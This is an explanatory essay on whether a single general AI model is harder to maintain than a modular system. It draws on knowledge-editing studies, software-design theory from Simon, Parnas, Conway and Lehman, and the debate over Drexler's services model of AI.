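# Monolithic and modular AI systems: is a single general model harder to maintain?

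## What monolithic and modular mean for an AI system

In a monolithic system, developers build, change and release all the functions as a unit. A modular system consists of parts that they can change or replace individually without changing the others. Both terms come from software engineering. An argument associated with the engineer Eric Drexler holds that a single AI model that does every task will be brittle and costly to maintain, and that systems assembled from specialised parts will work better, as modular programs have.

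### Weights, training and the missing line of code

A language model is a program that takes in text and repeatedly computes which piece of text should come next until it has produced an answer. It does this with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. Even a small model has billions of weights, and nobody sets them by hand.

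Training sets the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred independent experts, describes the stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In fine-tuning, developers then train the model on a narrower set of examples to suit it to a particular job, such as work with radiological images.

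In an ordinary program, a thirty-day refund window is a number on one line of a file. A programmer can find the line, change 30 to 14, and look up which other parts of the program use that number. A language model has no such line, because training spreads the rule over many weights that also take part in grammar, arithmetic and other tasks.

The best-known family of methods for editing a model's weights directly, called locate-then-edit, finds a layer that contributes heavily to a fact and changes only that layer. The layer multiplies a list of numbers *k* (roughly, the subject of the question) by a grid of weights *W*, and the result *v* influences the answer. The editor computes a change Δ such that (*W* + Δ)*k* gives the *v* needed for the new answer, while changing the outputs for other inputs as little as possible. But because the layer uses the same grid for every input, the output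 for another input *k′* shifts by Δ*k′*. In the standard solution, that shift grows with the overlap between *k* and *k′*.

One such edit may do little harm, but a long series can. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 edits one after another to a version of Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion weights. Two leading methods broke down after about 2,000 edits: new edits stopped working, and the model's general command of language collapsed. Computing all the edits jointly worked even at 10,000. The team then derived a rule for making edits one at a time that gives the same result as the joint calculation. People can therefore overwrite thousands of short facts in a model's weights.

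Whether an edit leaves the rest of the model intact is less clear. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods, though not that newer rule, and found consistent damage to core abilities. They attribute the damage to the uneven strength of a model's internal signals, which are strong in some directions and extremely faint in others. In the Llama model they measured, the strongest signal was at least four million times the faintest in every layer they list. An edit too small to matter in a strong direction can overwhelm the signal in a faint one, and later layers pass the distortion on. A simple system that stored new facts as text and looked them up when needed beat every weight-editing method in every condition they tried.

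### Three levels at which a system can be divided

"Monolithic" can describe the network, the product built around it, or the organisation that looks after it.

A dense model uses all its weights for every piece of text. A mixture of experts divides its weights into blocks and uses only some of them each time. Designers can also leave the main model fixed and add an adapter, a small set of weights for one task.

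An AI product usually contains more than a neural network. In the terms of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system. ChatGPT combines several models of different sizes with a chat window, web access and other software, and a router decides which model handles each input. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) divides the components of such a compound AI system into models, algorithms that direct the work, and tools such as databases or calculators.

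At the level of the organisation, whether a system is monolithic or modular depends on who can change which part without waiting for somebody else. For example, one company may run its customer service chatbot on a model that another company trains and releases.

A system can be modular at one of these levels and monolithic at another. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) points out that a mixture of experts has a divided network but normally a single developer, who controls all the blocks. The Marin project does the reverse, opening the training process to outside participants but merging their work into one model. The paper proposes that contributors supply separate specialised models, each of which stays identifiable inside the larger system. A claim about maintenance therefore has to specify the level, because dividing a network into blocks may save computation but still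 leave customers with one indivisible release.

### When the refund policy changes

Suppose a shop runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about refunds, does the arithmetic, and writes code for the shop's web team. The shop then cuts its refund window from thirty days to fourteen and adds a 15 per cent fee on opened goods.

In the most monolithic arrangement, the shop has fine-tuned one model on its refund rules, and the model answers from its weights. To change the policy, staff write new examples, retrain the model and check the result. They also have to check its coding and arithmetic, because the same weights produce those.

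An easier fix would be to leave the weights alone and put the new rules in the prompt, the text that accompanies each question. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, using the open model Qwen-3-32B and made-up business policies with conditions nested three deep. With the policy in its prompt, the untrained model completed 53 per cent of tasks. The team then trained a policy into the weights, and their best method reached 47 per cent with no policy in the prompt. But this training made new rules much harder to apply. When the team replaced the old policy with a new one, success never rose above 8 per cent. When the new rules overrode only part of the old policy, success reached 25 per cent at best, and was zero with ordinary fine-tuning alone.

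An overlapping team got a different result with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers found by trial and error. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, trained a model of seven billion weights on decision rules about pictures, then put amended rules in its prompt. On the text-only version of the rules, it answered correctly 59 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent for the same model without the training. Part of that gap arose because the untrained model could barely follow the original rules either. Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger general model of the time, scored 90 per cent on the original text-only rules with only the policy in its prompt, while the small model scored 78 after training. On a separate set of rules about calling tools, the trained model led by 81 to 56. A model trained on a policy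 can therefore still follow amendments to it, but how well it does so depends heavily on the training method.

One practical reason to put the policy in the weights is cost, because an operator that keeps it in the prompt pays to process it again with each question. Wang and colleagues estimate that the policy text in commercial assistants runs to as many as 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while a typical question takes 50 to 200. Their training cut prompt length by up to 94 per cent.

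In the middle arrangement, one general model reads the refund policy from a document and passes the arithmetic to a calculator. An employee can change the policy by editing the document, which leaves the model's weights, and so its ability to write code, unchanged. When a customer returns an opened kettle, the model finds the fee in the document, sends the price and the percentage to the calculator, and puts the result in its reply. Using outside software this way is called tool use, and it is common enough to have standard tests. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes one, τ-bench, in which a model serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop, follows a written list of rules, and looks up orders and issues refunds through tools.

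Editing a document is easy, but the model can still misapply it when answering a customer. On the invented policies above, Qwen-3-32B's success rate fell from 82 to 53 per cent as the conditions went from one level of nesting to three. Qwen-3-32B is a mid-sized model from 2025, and stronger models make fewer such mistakes.

The arrangement also depends on the model giving the document due priority over whatever its weights contain about refunds, and changes to the weights can upset that balance unnoticed. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to a small model through an adapter. The model's score on a broad test of knowledge did not change, but it distinguished less sharply between credible and non-credible retrieved passages, even on facts that Anand had never edited. The spread of the measure used for this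 fell by 36 per cent. A shop that edited its model's weights and also relied on documents could have the same problem without the usual checks detecting it.

In the most modular arrangement, a router sends refund questions to one specialised model and coding requests to another. The team can retrain or replace the refund model without retesting the coding model. But the router can misdirect a question, and some requests involve both models' subjects. To answer "Write a script that totals this month's refunds", for example, the coding model needs the refund rules. If it has its own copy, somebody must remember to update that copy too when the rules change.

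When two parts of a system keep separate copies of a rule, the copies can end up contradicting each other. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline's chatbot had told a bereaved customer that the deadline for claiming a reduced fare was 90 days after the ticket was issued. The same reply linked to an Air Canada web page that ruled out claims after travel. The tribunal held the airline liable and awarded C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada gave no information about what kind of chatbot it was, so the case is not evidence against any particular model design. It does show that parts that share a rule are safe to change separately only if they take the rule from a single source.

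Two terms from software design describe what went wrong there. An interface defines the information and operations that one part of a system makes available to another. Coupling is the degree to which a change in one part requires or causes changes in others. Splitting a system helps its maintainers only if the interfaces keep coupling low. *Beyond Monolithic Models* (Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola, 2026) illustrates this with a company assistant much like the shop's. If the rules are in the weights, a change of policy means retraining and retesting everything. If they are scattered through prompts, the edit is quick but it is hard to tell what else it affects. The paper proposes checkpoints between the parts and a separate, versioned file for the rules, so that staff can test a new policy at the checkpoint and withdraw it if it fails. The paper argues that this design would bring savings,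 but they have not yet been measured.

Many products are close to the middle form. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that had deployed AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Fourteen teams used off-the-shelf models without adjusting the weights. In a wider survey, 59 per cent of deployed systems combined more than one model, although only 22 respondents answered that question. Modularity is therefore a matter of degree, and counting a system's parts is a poor way to measure it. *From Overload to Insights* (2026) compared two prototypes of an assistant for scientists at European XFEL, an X-ray laser facility in Germany. The second was more complex but easier to maintain, because staff could configure or swap its main components independently. This is one project's judgement of its own work,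 but it fits the refund example.

### Four jobs, and who does them

Maintenance covers four jobs, and a design that makes one easier may do little for another. Correcting means fixing a fault, such as the assistant charging the fee on unopened goods. Updating means keeping up with a change in the world, such as the new refund window. Extending means adding an ability, such as handling exchanges as well as refunds. Removing means taking something out, such as a discontinued scheme that the assistant must no longer offer. Removal is simple if the scheme exists only in a document, but if it is also in the model's weights, the model may go on offering it after the document is deleted.

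The danger in all four jobs is a regression, where something that worked before the change fails after it. Who has to deal with a regression depends on the organisation. A company that trains a model can alter its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers keep large models current by continually fine-tuning them and giving them access to outside databases, without repeating pre-training. A company that builds on someone else's model usually works with documents, tools, prompts and the choice of model, and can fine-tune only as far as the supplier permits.

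Builders also have to repair their systems after model changes they did not ask for, even when the new version may be a clear improvement for the supplier. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed described fine-tuning as brittle, because a new version of the underlying model meant paying for the training again. Teams had also built their prompts and tests around the behavior of a particular model, and some kept an old version running beside the new one because the upgrade broke their workflows.

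### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the case for modular AI runs as follows.

1. Large undivided systems become hard to change. The evidence comes from ordinary software: theories of design, statistics on codebases, and the histories of companies that split their systems or merged them again.

2. A single general model is such a system. Experiments that change one ability of a model and look for damage to the others bear on this most directly, as do comparisons of successive versions. The analogy with software could fail here, since no programmer has to read the weights in order to improve them, and retraining can renew the whole model at once.

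3. Modular AI systems avoid the problem at acceptable cost. This calls for experiments on networks with separable parts, on specialised models and tools against general models, and on groups of models that share a task. The cost includes lost accuracy, running expenses and the labour of looking after the interfaces. In three case studies Gravara and colleagues came within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of a single model's accuracy while cutting running costs by up to 71 per cent, but they did not measure the work of maintenance.

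4. So modular systems will be, or should be, preferred. "Will be" is a forecast, and the record of deployed products can test it. "Should be" depends on what the owner values: a company might reasonably accept a system that is harder to maintain if it performs better, or if its supplier replaces it every few months anyway.

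## Why software designers divide programs into modules

The premise that large undivided systems become hard to change rests on theory that dates mostly from the 1960s and 1970s. That theory builds on a lecture by Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) asked why so many complex systems, from living cells to business firms, consist of parts that in turn consist of smaller parts.

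### Simon's watchmakers

Simon begins his answer with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who build watches of about 1,000 parts each and have to stop work whenever the telephone rings. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on.

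Suppose a watchmaker has a 1 in 100 chance of being interrupted while adding each part. Tempus adds all 1,000 parts without interruption with probability 0.99^1000, or fewer than 50 times in a million attempts. Hora has to complete 111 units for each watch (a hundred small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but he finishes each of them with probability 0.99^10, or about nine times in ten. Tempus therefore needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each success. He also loses about 20 times as much work at each interruption, but Hora has 111 times as many units to complete. Since 20,000 × 20 ÷ 111 is roughly 4,000, Simon concluded that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long to make a watch.

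That figure is about double what it should be. The expected number of steps to complete a unit of *n* parts is ((1 − *p*)^−*n* − 1) ÷ *p*. This gives about 2.3 million steps per watch for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora, a ratio of roughly 2,000. Simon's shortcut counts five parts for each of Hora's attempts, but nine in ten of those attempts succeed and use all ten parts.

The result depends far more on how often the telephone rings. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the same formula gives about 1,720 steps for Tempus and 1,116 for Hora. If the telephone never rings, Tempus is faster, because Hora has 110 extra joins to make. Dividing the work therefore adds a fixed amount of work, and it saves time overall only when interruptions are common enough.

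Simon warned readers not to take the number seriously, and the parable is about building things, whereas maintenance means changing them. His account of "nearly decomposable" systems is more useful for understanding maintenance. In such a system, the parts within each subsystem affect one another strongly, while the subsystems affect one another weakly. Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room even out after a few hours, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

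Let *r*ᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows between cubicles *i* and *j* for each degree of difference. If a table of these rates lists each room's cubicles together, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and everything outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. Each room then behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict how temperatures in the building will change over the long run. In a program with this structure, somebody who changes one part needs only a summary of the rest.

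Simon noted that very few conceivable systems have this property. He thought it was common in nature because systems with stable intermediate forms can evolve much faster than others. Programs do not acquire it through evolution, so their designers have to create the weak links deliberately.

### Hiding the decisions that may change

Simon's theory leaves open where to divide a program. In the early 1970s, most programmers drew a flowchart of the program's task and made each step a module. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, argued that this is almost always a mistake and used a small indexing program to show why.

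The program reads lines of text and produces further versions of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. For example, it makes "chase mice cats" and "mice cats chase" from "cats chase mice". It then prints all the versions in alphabetical order, so a reader can look up a line under any of its words.

David Parnas divided this program in two ways. In the flowchart version, one module reads the lines into memory, a second works out the shifted versions, a third sorts them and a fourth prints the result. The modules work directly on shared tables in memory, so they all depend on the format of those tables. In the version Parnas preferred, a separate line-storage module holds the text. Any other module that needs, say, the third character of the second word of line 7 must call a function that returns it, so nothing outside line storage depends on how the text is stored. Parnas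 called this principle information hiding. He then went through five decisions that a programmer might later want to reverse.

| Decision that changes | What must be altered in the flowchart version | What must be altered with information hiding |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Input module | Input module |
| Keeping all the lines in memory at once | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | Every module | Line storage |
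| Keeping an index of the shifted lines instead of full copies | Shifting, sorting and output modules | Shifting module |
| Sorting the whole list once, in advance | Sorting and output modules | Sorting module |

The two versions have almost the same number of modules, five and six counting the module that runs the others, but they differ in what the modules hide from each other. Parnas therefore advised designers to start by listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and to give each one a module that hides it from the rest. The shop's refund window is one such decision.

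The example is only an illustration. The program is small enough for a good programmer to write in a week or two, Parnas chose the five changes himself, and he said his judgement that the second version is easier to understand was subjective. But the table shows how a program can consist of tidy modules and still be hard to change.

Parnas also observed that the two versions could use the same algorithms and even produce identical running code, and would then differ only in the form that people read and change. Developers have no such readable version of a language model's weights.

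### Modules as options

In *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (2002), Kim Clark and Carliss Baldwin of Harvard Business School tried to estimate the value of being able to change one part of a design at a time. They had developed the idea in their book *Design Rules* (2000). In finance, an option is the right, but not the obligation, to make a trade. A team that designs a new version of a module has a similar right, because it can install the new version if it is better and otherwise keep the old one.

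Suppose a program has two parts, and a redesign of either is equally likely to add 10 to the program's value or subtract 10. If the parts are inseparable, the owner has to accept both redesigns or neither. Both succeed a quarter of the time, for a gain of 20, and otherwise the owner gains nothing, so the average gain is 5. If the parts are separate modules, the owner can keep each success and reject each failure. Each redesign then adds 5 on average, for a total of 10.

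More generally, if *X*ᵢ is the change in value from redesigning part *i*, then

max(*X*₁, 0) + … + max(*X*ₙ, 0) ≥ max(*X*₁ + … + *X*ₙ, 0).

One option on the whole design is worth the sum of the module outcomes or zero, whichever is larger. Separate options on each module are together worth at least that much, because their total value is never negative and never less than the sum of the outcomes. If the outcomes are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero, the modular design is worth √*n* times as much on average, where *n* is the number of modules, so a design with 25 modules is worth five times as much.

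The advantage shrinks if the redesigns tend to succeed or fail together, and it disappears if they always do. It also shrinks when a new version of one part is useless without a matching change in another. The inequality leaves out costs, which Clark and Baldwin include. They distinguish hidden modules, whose internal decisions affect nobody else, from visible ones, which contain the "design rules" that the designers of hidden modules must obey. The net value of the option to redesign a module depends on the module's visibility, the cost of trying out new designs, and how widely the quality of those designs varies. The owner should go ahead only if these values add up to more than the cost of creating the modular architecture.

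In practice, companies can rarely calculate this value and compare it with the cost. A trader can use a share's past prices to estimate how much its price varies, but most designs have no market price and no comparable history. The theory still gives a good reason to expect that separate parts are worth having.

### Boundaries between teams

In *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968), the programmer Melvin Conway argued that a designer's organisation has usually settled much of where the module boundaries go before the designer chooses them. His thesis, now known as Conway's law, is that organisations produce designs that copy their own patterns of communication.

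If two parts of a system work together, their designers must at some point have communicated to agree on an interface. Designers of unconnected parts had nothing to negotiate. A diagram of the parts and their connections therefore matches a diagram of the teams and their contacts, except that parts designed by the same team appear as a single point in the team diagram. Conway conceded in a note that the claim might be trivial, depending on what counts as meaningful negotiation.

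Conway's more substantial claim is that the organisation comes first and restricts the design. Eight people form 28 possible pairs and fifty form 1,225, so a large organisation has to limit who talks to whom, which rules out any design that would need the missing conversations. Conway gives the example of a research company that assigned five people to write a COBOL compiler and three to write an ALGOL compiler. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

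An anecdote like that cannot establish how strong the effect is. *Hidden Structure* (Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak, 2014) provides some broader support. It found that programs developed openly by scattered contributors tended to have smaller groups of mutually dependent files than programs from closed teams on one site. If Conway was right, Parnas's advice is hard to follow, since a decision that belongs in one module may be split between two departments.

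### How programs decay

Even a well-divided program may not stay that way once other people start to modify it. Meir Lehman, of Imperial College London, spent decades studying this problem. In *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited*, he traces the work to a 1968 study of how people develop software, which led him to examine the growth of OS/360, IBM's operating system for its mainframes. Over twenty years he developed eight "laws" of software evolution.

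Two of the eight laws make up the theory of decay. Under the law of continuing change, the owners of programs used for real-world activities must keep adapting them as needs shift, or the programs become less and less satisfactory. Under the law of increasing complexity, each such program grows more complex as it changes, "unless work is done to maintain or reduce it", in the 1996 wording reproduced in the notes *Laws of Software Evolution*. This exception makes the law hard to refute, because if a program stays simple, one can always say that somebody did the work. In practice, each change creates two jobs, making the change and repairing the structure it disturbs, and a team in a hurry can put off the repair. Programmers call this postponed work technical debt.

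Very few shortcuts may be enough to do serious damage, as one can see from a measure that Baldwin and colleagues call propagation cost. To calculate it, draw a grid with one row and one column for each file in a program. Put a 1 in row A, column B, if file A depends on file B, so that a change in B may force a change in A. Then do the same for every indirect dependency: if A depends on B and B depends on C, row A also gets a 1 in column C. Finally, put a 1 where each file's row meets its own column, since a change to a file always affects that file. With *N* files,

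propagation cost = (number of 1s in the grid) ÷ *N*².

It is the share of the program that a change to a randomly chosen file could affect, on average.

Take six files, A to F, so that the grid has 36 cells.

- If A depends on B, B on C, and so on round to F, which depends on A, then the files form one cycle. Every file depends on every other, and the propagation cost is 36/36, or 100 per cent.
- If A, B and C form one cycle and D, E and F another, each file depends on three files, counting itself. The propagation cost is 18/36, or 50 per cent.
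- If a programmer then makes C depend on D, files A, B and C each depend on all six, while D, E and F still depend on three. The propagation cost is 27/36, or 75 per cent.

Counting direct dependencies would not distinguish the single cycle from the pair of cycles, because each has six. Once C depends on D, one more link in the opposite direction, such as from F to A, would bring the propagation cost back to 100 per cent, so two careless additions would cancel the whole benefit of the division. By contrast, Baldwin and colleagues give an example of six files with no cycles, in which A depends on B and C, B on D, C on E, and E on F. Its propagation cost is 15/36, or 42 per cent.

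Propagation cost measures how much of a program a change could affect, which may be much more than it does affect. It doesn't account for how well the interfaces would contain the change. Nearly every module in Parnas's preferred design depends on line storage, and the grid would record all those dependencies. But a programmer can change how the text is stored without touching the other modules, because the interface stays the same.

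The economist Robin Hanson claims that systems that people have modified many times become ever harder to modify, until their owners discard them. This claim is stronger than Lehman's later wording, but the law of continuing change originally had a similar ending. In the 1974 wording given in *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (2013), change continues until it is cheaper to replace the system with "a new or restructured" one. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire disagrees with Hanson, arguing that programmers can rewrite a system one part at a time.

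Whether programmers can replace the parts separately depends on the coupling. With two separate cycles, a team can rewrite A, B and C without looking at the other three files. In the single cycle of six, a new version of any file may force changes in the other five, unless it keeps the old interface exactly. But a rewrite that keeps every interface also keeps every link between the files, and in a decayed program those links are a large part of the problem. Programmers then have to cut some of the dependencies before they can replace the parts separately. They can do this, so Hanson's ending is not inevitable. But it is the structural work in Lehman's proviso, and an owner who has neglected it for years may well find it cheaper to start again. Lemire's remedy is therefore easiest to apply to a system that is already modular.

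### What modules cost

Parnas's method requires designers to list the decisions that are likely to change before anyone has tried to change them, so each interface is partly a forecast. Parnas got one wrong in his own example and called it a design error. He specified that the shifting module would supply the shifted lines in a particular order, which the rest of the program didn't need. This ruled out a later design in which the module produced the lines in alphabetical order and the sorting module had nothing to do. Such errors must be much harder to avoid in a large program, which involves many more decisions and has a longer life.

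Mistakes in the boundaries between modules are also harder to correct than errors inside a module. A programmer can fix a badly written sorting routine alone, but changing an interface affects every part that relies on it, and often involves the teams that own those parts. By the time someone wants to change the boundaries, the organisation has usually arranged itself around them. Conway thought that the first design is almost never the best possible one, so he wanted organisations to stay flexible, but he also observed that people find it painful and expensive to abandon what they have made.

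Designers can also divide a system too finely. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, a simulation study by Sendil Ethiraj and Daniel Levinthal, found that too little division slowed adaptation and could lock a system into an inferior design. Too much division was worse, because designs with excessively small modules cycled through changes without improving. In the extreme case, useful adaptation could stop altogether.

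Boundaries can also make a system slower or more wasteful, because they prevent designers from optimising across them. In Parnas's flowchart version, control passes from one module to the next only a few times. With information hiding, the program may call another module each time it needs a single character, and every call takes time. Parnas proposed a tool that would copy the called instructions into the place that needed them, so that the boundary would exist in the source code but not in the running program. Compilers now do this routinely, but they cannot do it for parts that run as separate programs and communicate over a network, as microservices do.

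Some problems are hard to divide whatever tools the designers have. Baldwin and colleagues describe four components that share a limited space, so enlarging one leaves less room for the others. If four teams choose their dimensions independently, each choice may force the other teams to revise theirs, and this can lead to several rounds of revision. A fixed allowance for each component would prevent this, but it would also waste any room a team did not need, which a single team designing all four components could use.

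## The argument carried over to AI, and the replies to it

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) applied the software designers' reasoning to AI, though his main concern was safety. He argued that a growing collection of services could provide the same abilities as a single agent that pursues its own goals and improves itself, which was how many writers at the time pictured advanced AI. He also argued that the services would be easier to control. He defined a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program.

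### How narrow services could add up to general ability

Drexler argues that a collection of narrow services can fill gaps in its coverage, because developing a new service is itself a service. He pictures each service as a tile that covers part of the space of possible tasks. When a task falls between the tiles, a second layer of systems trains a new service for it, which takes time and money on first use. A third layer of slower and costlier systems carries out AI research. To match tasks with services, software would place both in a high-dimensional space, with related ones close together, and pick the services nearest to the task. Online shops already recommended products this way in 2019, and a search among more than ten million candidates took milliseconds.

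Drexler wrote that this fits established software practice, which defines a system by its functions and interfaces and divides large functions into smaller ones to keep it maintainable. He also separated development from use. Deployed copies of a system do not change themselves. Developers collect experience from all of them, build a new version, and test it before release. This is good practice, but it doesn't favour modular systems, because a company with one general model can do the same.

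The claim that does favour modular systems is that developers get broad abilities best by combining focused ones. Drexler asked what inputs a single system would take, and how developers would score it, if they trained it end to end, directly from inputs to results, on conversation, driving and AI research together. He noted that researchers had trouble transferring skill even between similar games. Developers of language models have since found a workable method for tasks that people can put into text. They pre-train a model on text and fine-tune it on many kinds of task, which produces a single model that converses, programs and solves mathematical problems. Drexler underestimated how many kinds of task one model could handle, although products built on such models do contain many of the separate tools he expected.

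### A manager and its specialists

In another version of the argument, a manager model hands each part of a job to a specialist. For example, one large network could learn to make explanatory videos from finished ones, but a builder can also have a language model write the script, a speech model read it aloud and an image model supply the pictures. Examples of good writing, speech and pictures are more plentiful separately than together. Suppliers have already trained and tested the specialists, so the builder can rent them. A specialist can also have the rules of its task built in, as a chess program does, which makes some errors impossible.

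People who favour this design concede that its advantages may not last. A general model may eventually learn to do what a specialist does, but not the other way round. A fixed chain can rule out a better method that a general model would have found, and skill in one field sometimes carries over to another. In video, for example, developers now train single models that generate pictures and speech together. Supporters of the design reply that efficiency still matters. A general model may do better to call a specialist than to learn the specialist's skill itself, just as people use calculators even though they could learn to do long sums in their heads.

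Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, apply the argument directly to maintenance. They propose a router that chooses among thousands of existing models, guided by "judges", models that assess other models for qualities such as factual accuracy or legal soundness. They argue that developers patch a general model's mistakes with further training, which causes new faults elsewhere. Specialists are easier to repair because right answers are clearer in a narrow field, experts in that field can help, and there is less to retest. For example, if a general model covers 20 fields with 500 tests each, a careful developer reruns 10,000 tests after every change, compared with 500 for a specialist in one field.

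Many of the paper's authors work at Martian, a company that develops routers. The saving also depends on the specialists being independent, and Quirke and colleagues acknowledge that many of them will be versions of the same foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular uses. If that model has a fault, every specialist built on it can have the same fault, and developers who switch to a better foundation model have to adapt each specialist again. The judges need maintenance too, because a router's results depend heavily on the quality of its judge, according to evidence the paper cites.

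### Why a boundary may not isolate a learned part

In a 2015 paper on technical debt in machine learning, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described a problem they called "changing anything changes everything". Schuler and colleagues, who build on that work, attribute it to entanglement: training adjusts all of a model's weights together to improve one overall score, so changing some weights alters what the others should be.

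Even a model with two weights shows the effect. Suppose a shop predicts how far its weekly refunds will be above or below average as 2*x*₁ + 3*x*₂, where the two inputs average zero, vary equally widely and have a correlation of 0.5. If a developer removes *x*₁ and retrains the model, the best weight for *x*₂ also changes, from 3 to 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4, because *x*₂ partly predicts the missing *x*₁.

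Putting the learned parts in separate models does not necessarily prevent this. For example, one model might estimate when a parcel will arrive, and another might use that estimate to answer customers. If the first model's estimates are always two days too late, the second may learn to subtract two days. Correcting the first model would then make the second give customers dates that are two days too early. An ordinary check of the interface would miss the error because the format of the estimate would not have changed.

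Parnas's line-storage module worked because the rest of the program had no access to the format it hid. But training picks up any regularity that improves the score, including another part's mistakes. Schuler and colleagues therefore want interfaces between learned parts to specify statistical properties as well as formats, such as how often a part is right when it reports 90 per cent confidence. A specified limit on average error would have exposed the pessimistic parcel model before the other model came to depend on it. However, they note that such checks verify only what the interface specifies, not everything that later parts do with it.

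The problem is smaller where one side of the boundary is ordinary code or text, because people can state exactly what that side does. Singh, Bastos and Mulang' (2026) argue in *Position: Avoid Overstretching LLMs for every Enterprise Task* that businesses should draw the boundary there. In their design, small language models only turn messages into structured data, such as "item: kettle; opened: yes". Ordinary code then looks up the rules and works out the answer. The code also decides when to call a model, whereas in many current products a large model decides when to call the tools.

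They support the design with a proof. Let *X* be the customer's message, *Z* the relevant facts in the company's records, and *Y* = *h*(*X*, *Z*) the correct answer. If *Y* still depends on *Z* once *X* is known, no model given only *X* can always be right. Suppose the correct answer to a certain question is yes in 70 per cent of cases and no in the rest, depending on records that the model does not have. Its best strategy is to always answer yes, which is wrong 30 per cent of the time. If the records are complete and the rules correct, a system that looks them up fails only when it misinterprets the message, which might happen 5 per cent of the time.

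The proof compares the modular system with a small model that has no access to the records, and the limit does not apply to a large general model that reads the same records. Singh and colleagues argue against using such a model mainly on the grounds of cost and ease of control. They argue that once the records and rules supply most of the answer, a large model's extra ability is wasted. They accept that large models suit open-ended or occasional work, and planning in which the steps become clear only along the way.

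### How large the parts will be

Even if an AI system has many parts, one of them may do nearly all the work. Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), on his blog Overcoming Bias, approaches this through the economics of firms. Most economists now reject Marx and Engels's prediction that a few giant firms would take over the economy, because a firm gains from doing a job itself only under certain conditions. These are mainly when the job needs tight coordination with the firm's central decisions or when a contract with an outside supplier is hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient.

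If AI services follow the same pattern, tasks will stay separate where people can easily specify them. Calculating a restocking fee is such a task, because it takes a price and a percentage and produces an amount. Nobody can write a comparable specification for understanding what a customer wants, so that ability will probably stay in the same model as the reasoning that depends on it. The comparison is loose, since it concerns who supplies a service more than how they build it, and one firm can own many modules. Hanson himself expected large AI systems to have much internal structure. He thought Drexler's critics were repeating the beginner's mistake of underestimating how hard it is to make large unstructured software.

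Hanson quotes one of those critics, the researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo argued that many complex tasks do not divide cleanly, and that if many services need similar abilities, it may be more efficient to merge them. He also thought that a system would become uncompetitive if people had to be able to understand every module's role and interfaces.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned the objection into a dilemma in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He expects that anyone who splits AI into services will either "fail to capture the heart of intelligence", which makes the services irrelevant, or end up with "enough AGI in one of your siloes" to bring back the whole problem of making AI safe. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's.

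Drexler's earlier report contains a partial reply: a service can have a narrow task and broad knowledge. A first-rate translation system might need to know history, psychology and engineering, but its only job is to turn one text into another. The narrow task may help with safety, the subject of the dispute, but it does much less for maintenance. If a translation system holds all that knowledge in its weights, correcting it could be as hard as correcting a general model.

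Wei Dai, commenting on Rohin Shah's summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, suggested that a service for predicting how disruptive new technologies will be might not stay narrow. It has little past data to learn from, so it might need a general-purpose reasoner, which could replace many of the other services. Many current products resemble the second half of Soares's dilemma, because one general model does most of the reasoning and a change to it can affect everything.

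### Structure that people design and structure that training finds

The best-known argument against designed structure is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton observed that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built their own understanding of the problem into their systems, and that general methods that could use more computing power had overtaken those systems. Shah made a similar point against Drexler, arguing that a system trained end to end works better than one with designed stages when such training is possible. He expected the collection of services to arrive first, because structured approaches need less computing power, but he expected a single agent to outperform it at most tasks later.

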